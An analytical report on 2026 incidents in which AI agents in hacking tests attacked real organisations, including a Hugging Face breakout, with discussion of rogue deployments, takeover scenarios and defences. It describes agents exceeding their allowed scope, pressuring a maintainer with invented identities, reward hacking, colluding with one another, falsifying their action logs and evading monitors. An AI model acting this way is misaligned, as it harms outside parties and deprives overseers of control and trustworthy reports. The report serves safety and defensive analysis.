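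AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted challenges on two test networks. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. They didn't explain what agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

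Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the two models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public.

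In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

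On the morning of July 28, about three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of what the agents did.

### Meta, Moonshot and another OpenAI case

The mistake at Irregular also exposed real organisations to other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed that one of its models exploited a weakness after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Cyber Daily, it made several changes inside the systems of an organisation that Meta has not named. Irregular said the model had not escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated.

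An OpenAI model in the same testing environment broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI says Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data.

Much about the Meta case remained unclear in August. In a letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, asked for a timeline, the model's full instructions, the date Meta told the victim, and whether the model could have reached any critical infrastructure. The letter also describes all the incidents as successful efforts by models to get onto the internet from sealed environments. That fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, but at Irregular the internet connection was already open.

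The case involving Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was much milder. Frontier Security, which tests AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had gone online during a hacking test and looked up the answer. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that the model did not break into anyone's systems. The test environment's settings allowed some internet connections. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports a disagreement about who was responsible. Frontier Security called the access a leak, while AISI, which makes the software used to build the environment, said its users are responsible for the settings.

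Kimi K3's behaviour matters mainly because the tested version was publicly available, whereas the other companies' incidents involved unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. Its restraint towards other people's systems may be partly due to a lack of skill, or simply to having found the answer early.

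The table puts the incidents roughly in order of how much control the agents gained.

| Incident | How agents got online | Furthest step on real systems | Who discovered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Test settings allowed it | Read an answer on the internet | Frontier Security | Not reported |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI allowed it | Opened accounts and submitted malicious code, which a reviewer refused | AISI's security team | AISI stopped the runs |
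| Anthropic, research model | Left open by mistake | Broke into one application | Anthropic, in its July review | The model stopped |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Left open by mistake | Took credentials and reached a live database | Anthropic, in its July review | Not reported |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Left open by mistake | Operated a real website | Irregular | Not reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Left open by mistake | Made changes inside an organisation's systems | Not reported | Not reported |
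| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Left open by mistake | Ran code on 15 systems and went further into one company | Anthropic, in its July review | The registry removed the package |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Broke out of the test environment | Administrator access at Hugging Face; regained access at OpenAI after a clean-up | Hugging Face | Most agents stopped, cause unknown; Hugging Face locked out the rest |

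Only OpenAI's agents regained access after someone had removed it. The disclosures describe no other case in which a system's owner tried to remove an agent that was still active there, so the other cases are evidence of what agents can enter or change, but not of whether they can keep access.

### Were the tests at fault, or the models?

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure here means that training has given a model a tendency to do things its developer doesn't want. Even without such a tendency, a model instructed to break into systems could attack a real company if it treats everything it can reach as part of an exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were off limits.

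AISI's results make that less certain. Its instructions did name some systems as off limits, and Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders in about a fifth of its runs. Of Anthropic's own three models, the company's explanation fits the research model well, since it stopped once it understood where it was, but fits Opus 4.7 badly, since it worked out that its target was real and kept attacking. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, was less forgiving than the company's report. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as saying that no lab had a robust solution to these problems and that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic.

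In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". The number alone shows very little, since a simple script can produce thousands of actions without making a decision.

OpenAI is harsher about its own models. It calls their actions misaligned and says four patterns contributed to them: reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI found that agents had probed off-limits systems increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their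 task and joined it anyway. According to Platformer, the investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to cheating or hacking, but none of them did.

The think tank cep argues that the agents' coordination and OpenAI's failure to detect it mattered as much as reward hacking. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* states that OpenAI's monitoring missed the activity, which came to light about two months later through an outage. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, its staff saw the message board in late May and again on June 27, and the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand what it meant.

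Missing safeguards explain why nothing blocked the agents. OpenAI found that its product's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, which supports the view that the testers had created an unusual opportunity. But a filter only acts on what a model is already trying to do, so the lack of one can't explain why the agents attempted these actions. Anthropic's models also still had their ordinary safety training.

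Instructions seem to affect whether agents try to break into systems. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the rate at which agents compromised off-limits systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. That would reduce 700 attackers to about seven. The harm might not shrink in proportion, because hundreds of agents relied on access that a few had found, though a message board with so few readers might never have grown. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these models have a fixed urge to break into systems. It still leaves doubt about their judgement, because a model that stays within bounds only when reminded is a poor choice for work where somebody may forget to remind it.

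The artificial tasks mattered a great deal too. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI would probably have had far less trouble if all its tasks had been solvable. AISI made a similar mistake. Errors in its instructions led agents in some runs to believe they couldn't solve the challenge legitimately. But people also set impossible tasks in ordinary work, usually by accident. The first note on OpenAI's message board came from an agent that was missing a file, which could happen in any office. And in some of AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as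 intended.

The operational explanation is convincing for most of the incidents at Irregular, where agents had false instructions and an open connection. It is much less convincing for Hugging Face, where agents had to get past barriers OpenAI had set up and knew their target was outside their task.

### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra goes further. In an essay that Platformer quotes, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with agents taking over the AI company. Her starting point is the known cases of reward hacking six months earlier, in which single agents edited the tests they had to pass or opened answer files they weren't supposed to see. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days.

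She thinks another such jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. She expects agents to be capable of this within six months, by the end of February 2027. Such a deployment could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control over the development of their successors, and eventually over systems that governments and armies depend on.

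Cotra's 50% is her impression of how far along agents are, not a probability. We can infer little from it about how hard the remaining steps are. Stealth could be the step that delays agents. The July agents overloaded a service until it failed and set off several security alerts. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have. Agents were weak at stealth in METR's tests in early 2026, which is a reason to doubt that hiding would have been easy, though those tests involved older models.

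The evidence for her view is strongest on cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many of these volunteers believed they had already failed and had little to lose, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget under pressure from others. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Platformer also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who worries that AI systems may coordinate like this both better and much faster than people.

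The July agents came closer to seeking long-term power than any real case METR had known of earlier in the year, because they spent days accumulating power over real systems. But they were still trying to get a better test score, which gives an agent little reason to keep control of a server once the test is over. An agent with a longer-lasting goal would have a reason to keep control, and the incident doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

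The product safeguards are less reassuring about Cotra's scenario than about misuse by customers, because her scenario takes place inside an AI company, and OpenAI acknowledges that research models often run without those safeguards. The hundredfold reduction would help there only if the company applied the safeguards to its own research.

Some of the most important facts remain uncertain. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no case of Sol misleading them but couldn't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI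 says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research also covered only the period up to July 13. It did not examine the week from July 13 to 19, when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Platformer, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden deployment inside OpenAI after July 13, or even stolen model weights, although he doubts that either happened. OpenAI has since rebuilt the systems it knew the agents had compromised, and it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

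## When does an able agent get the opportunity, and what blocks it?

People give agents passwords, cloud budgets and permissions for ordinary work. These provide much of the access an agent would need to take over a system, though familiar security measures can limit what it does with that access. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. A week later, AISI reported that two models had taken over a test network that had many of the usual protections.

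### Access that people hand over

An employee's agent usually works through the employee's own account. According to 80,000 Hours, agents inside AI companies can generally use the same tools as the staff they work for, including those that start cloud jobs. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, adds that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with all of the user's permissions and without asking first. This is his informed impression, and he gives no figure for it.

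People do this because approving every step is tedious. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, the user spends 50 minutes a day on approvals, and the agent has to wait whenever the user is away.

Employees also tend to have far more access than any one task requires. A bookkeeper who helped move the company's website five years ago may still be able to delete it. The bookkeeper doesn't want to and would be fired for trying, so the company has been relying on their judgement, perhaps without realising it. An agent using the same account has the same access, and METR found that agents often overreach when a task is hard.

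An agent's access can outlast the work it was granted for. A company that creates an account for a new agent every week and never closes one will have 52 accounts after a year, even if only three of the agents are still working. Any intruder, human or AI, who gets into one of the other 49 accounts can use permissions that nobody needs any more.

Cunningham (2026) observes in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* that organisations are already using agents in live systems while standards and controls remain unsettled. The NCSC's guidance on agents is still interim. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells security products, but AI companies have had the same problem. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

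### Inside four AI companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the most detailed public study of what agents could do with this kind of access. It covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, and sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. According to the news site Forkast, the best models had reached the limit of METR's time-horizon tests, at 16 to 20 hours. They did much worse when they had to set their own direction. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop.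 The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, listed them for sale, and made scheduling mistakes that closed the shop for three days.

To assess motive, METR relied mainly on incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Forkast reports that at least 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

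Some agents also took resources they had no permission to use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model to solve a problem, but its assigned account had run out of credit. It noted that only the answers would be scored, then found someone online offering a different model for free. An agent that behaves like this inside an AI company might start unauthorised computing jobs just to finish its work. METR's finding that a motive was plausible therefore doesn't depend on agents wanting power for its own sake.

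METR found that an agent could get roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could, and hide this from casual oversight. The companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model got past the monitors with modest effort.

METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to do their difficult thinking in writing, where a monitor could read it. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it has to write out any long chain of reasoning. METR judged that monitors would have caught its researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

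The companies protected their model weights more strictly than their computing power. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to the weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions would have had to persuade a second person to approve. Not every developer had such a rule in May 2026.

METR therefore concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that agents could not have made them highly robust. An agent might start one with a few unnoticed actions, but to keep it running through an investigation, it would need its logs, cloud records and bills to match, because a single discrepancy could expose the deployment.

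The companies had no right to block the report, but METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its conclusions. It also says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell whose agents had the most opportunity. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### If agents stop making those mistakes

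Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about the company's own models. It first claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm unnoticed. It also assesses how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The safeguards include protection for the model weights, closed environments for training and testing, and human review of code.

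Anthropic is least confident about safeguards in the worst case, where a model pursues harmful aims everywhere and Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic calls a catastrophe in that case only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

Outsiders have been able to check this argument only in limited ways. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

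The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The report covers models up to July, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

Anthropic's low rating depends partly on its models' weakness at covert action, so it could become outdated as they improve. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks and try to set up a hidden deployment once in every million, that 1% of these attempts are competent, and that safeguards miss 10% of the competent ones. Of the 1,000 attempts, ten are competent and one succeeds. If better models make half of the attempts competent, 50 succeed. To get back to one, the company would have to make attempts 50 times rarer or cut the share of competent attempts that safeguards miss from 10% to 0.2%.

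An improvement of that size may be possible, since product instructions and a product harness could cut violations more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. But the same measures might be much less effective against an agent trying to hide.

A company that relies on its models' limits also needs to know when the models have passed those limits. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a company and its reviewers can't tell until months later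 whether a model has crossed a threshold, safeguards that depend on the threshold may arrive late.

### AISI attacks its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same defences as the live version but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, the kind an employee's agent would have, and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

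The staff tried three methods. They had models read the platform's source code and report weaknesses. They ran a model as an autonomous agent on the platform. They also had a security researcher work alongside a model and approve each action before it ran.

Several models found critical flaws that nobody at AISI had known about, and AISI has since fixed them. In the most striking case, an ordinary user could reach other users' work through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage costs. The whole project took less than £1,000 in usage costs, plus two weeks of staff time.

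Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most false alarms. Some of the supposed flaws were deliberate choices, and other parts of the system already guarded against others. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because only experienced engineers could sort the reports.

The exercise makes METR's concern about employee permissions more concrete. A capable model found a way past the limits on the researcher's account, and the search cost about as much as a hotel room. In this case, the people who paid for the search also owned the system, so they could repair it.

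### Limits on what an agent can reach

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program should have only the permissions its current task needs. AISI's exercise suggests that the rule helps even when it fails to keep an agent from the data. With an administrator's account, the agent could have read the data immediately. From a researcher's account, it needed five steps, each of which could have gone wrong or attracted attention. But an owner who knows only what the permissions are meant to allow may be badly wrong about what they actually allow.

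Limits on outbound connections control which outside machines a computer can contact. They can keep an agent from sending data out, fetching tools or attacking third parties. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents broke through these limits, while at Irregular somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

A mistake of the second kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three that the company disclosed in July. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system in January, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no further cases as serious. It would have been far less work to check before each exercise, from inside the test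 environment, that the environment was offline.

Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to an intruder who finds them. Suppose an employee leaves a copy of a key in a file, and an agent finds it at a random moment in the following year. If the key works for 90 days, there is about a 25% chance that it is still valid. If it works for one hour, the chance is about 0.01%. At OpenAI, agents regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, which quick expiry is meant to prevent. Quick expiry does little against an agent inside a working account, though, because the system keeps issuing the new credentials that the account needs to operate.

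### Checks on what an agent does

Human review means that a person checks what an agent proposes before it takes effect. This worked in AISI's July incident, when a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. An agent can still be useful under close supervision. In AISI's cloud exercise, the model did useful work even though a researcher had to approve every action.

The consequences of a refusal matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful changes. If the reviewer only asks for corrections and lets the agent try again, an agent that submits 20 harmful changes has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the first refusal leads somebody to investigate and remove the agent, that chance is 10%.

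Anomaly detection software looks for activity that is unusual for a system. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting product didn't flag anything the autonomous agent did, while a more advanced system identified some of its aggressive behaviour as abnormal. Monitoring products can therefore differ greatly in the protection they give.

Even weak detection can work against an agent that has to take many steps. At the 2% risk of detection per step used earlier for test networks, an agent would have only a 10% chance of getting through 114 steps unnoticed. Detection helps most against long projects, such as keeping copies running for months, and least when a single early action does lasting damage. An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents' message board and let the test continue.

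### Would good practice have stopped the real attacks?

The NCSC set out its view of the autumn's attacks on November 24, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It concluded that established good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software originally built for organisations to test their own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They exploited no new weaknesses. The agents' advantages were that they worked fast, cost little, learned quickly from failure and searched exhaustively.

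Good practice is harder to achieve when an attacker can search every machine. Suppose a company has set up 99.5% of its 10,000 machines properly, leaving 50 with a weakness. A human attacker with time to try 100 machines at random has about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 50. An agent that can recognise the weakness and tries all 10,000 will find every one, so the same 50 mistakes matter much more. The NCSC makes this point about forgotten keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which agents can now find in minutes.

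The attacks were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily. But the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and quiet attacks are less likely to be noticed. It warns that future tools may emphasize stealth more.

AISI published its Zero Energy results a week later. According to Zorz, the network had a single sign-on system, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Many real companies are less well defended, yet GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run.

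This result is consistent with the NCSC's November statement, which concerned attacks by real criminals and states. Astra also ran without safeguards and faced no human defenders. But the result limits how long the NCSC's reassurance can hold, because once open-weight models match Astra, attackers will be able to use that level of skill without safeguards.

The NCSC changed its emphasis on the day the results came out. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised them to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This advice is not new, but organisations now have to follow it faster. The NCSC also considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out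 of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* by fromIT, a company that sells security services.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Installing updates within hours helps only if somebody has written them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

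Finding flaws faster can leave a program's maintainers with a backlog of reports. They have to read every one, even though some will be less serious than they look, as AISI's engineers found with the reports on their own code.

Suppose a program's maintainers receive 1,000 reports, and each takes four hours to check and repair. One person working full-time would need more than two years to get through them, and a popular program may depend on two volunteers who work on it in their free evenings.

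After a repair is published, every organisation that uses the program still has to install it, which adds to the delay. Many test updates first, because a faulty one can stop their business as completely as an attack can. Meanwhile, attackers can use the repair to help them work out what the flaw was.

### Do better models favour attackers or defenders?

A simple model of this race shows why repair time matters so much. Suppose that attackers would take an average of *A* days to find a particular flaw and defenders an average of *D* days, and that defenders then need *F* days to repair it everywhere. If each side has a constant daily chance of finding the flaw, the chance that defenders finish before attackers find it is:

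*A* / (*A* + *D*) × e^(−*F*/*A*)

The first part is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The second is the chance that attackers still haven't found it when the repair is complete.

| Attackers' average search | Defenders' average search | Repair | Defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 50 days | 30 days | 49% |
| 10 days | 5 days | 30 days | 3% |
| 10 days | 5 days | 3 days | 49% |
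| 10 days | 5 days | 1 day | 60% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When AI makes both sides search ten times faster and repairs take as long as before, defenders lose badly, even though they still find flaws twice as fast as attackers. They have to repair flaws ten times faster to do as well as before. The model is pessimistic because it counts every flaw that attackers find as a defeat. Attackers never use many of the flaws they find, and the other safeguards may stop an attack after it begins.

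David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more in the short term. According to Martin, his reason is that autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) likewise argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though AI can still help them a lot.

Mistakes matter more for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next one, but a company whose own agent wrongly disconnects the payroll system can't pay its staff. A defensive agent that judged 100,000 events a day and was wrong about one in 1,000 would make 100 mistakes a day, so most companies would want a person to confirm its decisions. At night and at weekends, an attack may succeed before that person responds.

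Defenders have advantages that attackers seldom have. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, so some flaws never reach customers. It can give the model complete source code and documentation and let it search without interruption. Developers of closed models can also give defenders access to a new model before the public gets it, and AISI's exercise shows that a search can cost little. If companies also used AI to write and test repairs, *F* would fall along with *A* and *D*.

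Chismon's view seems right for existing software, which has accumulated flaws over years and is updated by thousands of organisations at their own pace. For new software from a well-run company, defenders could well have the advantage. Industrial equipment is in the worst position, because a plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to update a controller. With a repair time of 180 days, the chance that defenders finish first falls from 11% at the slower search speeds in the table to practically zero at the faster ones. Owners of such equipment have to rely on keeping attackers off the industrial network and on valves and switches that work without a computer.
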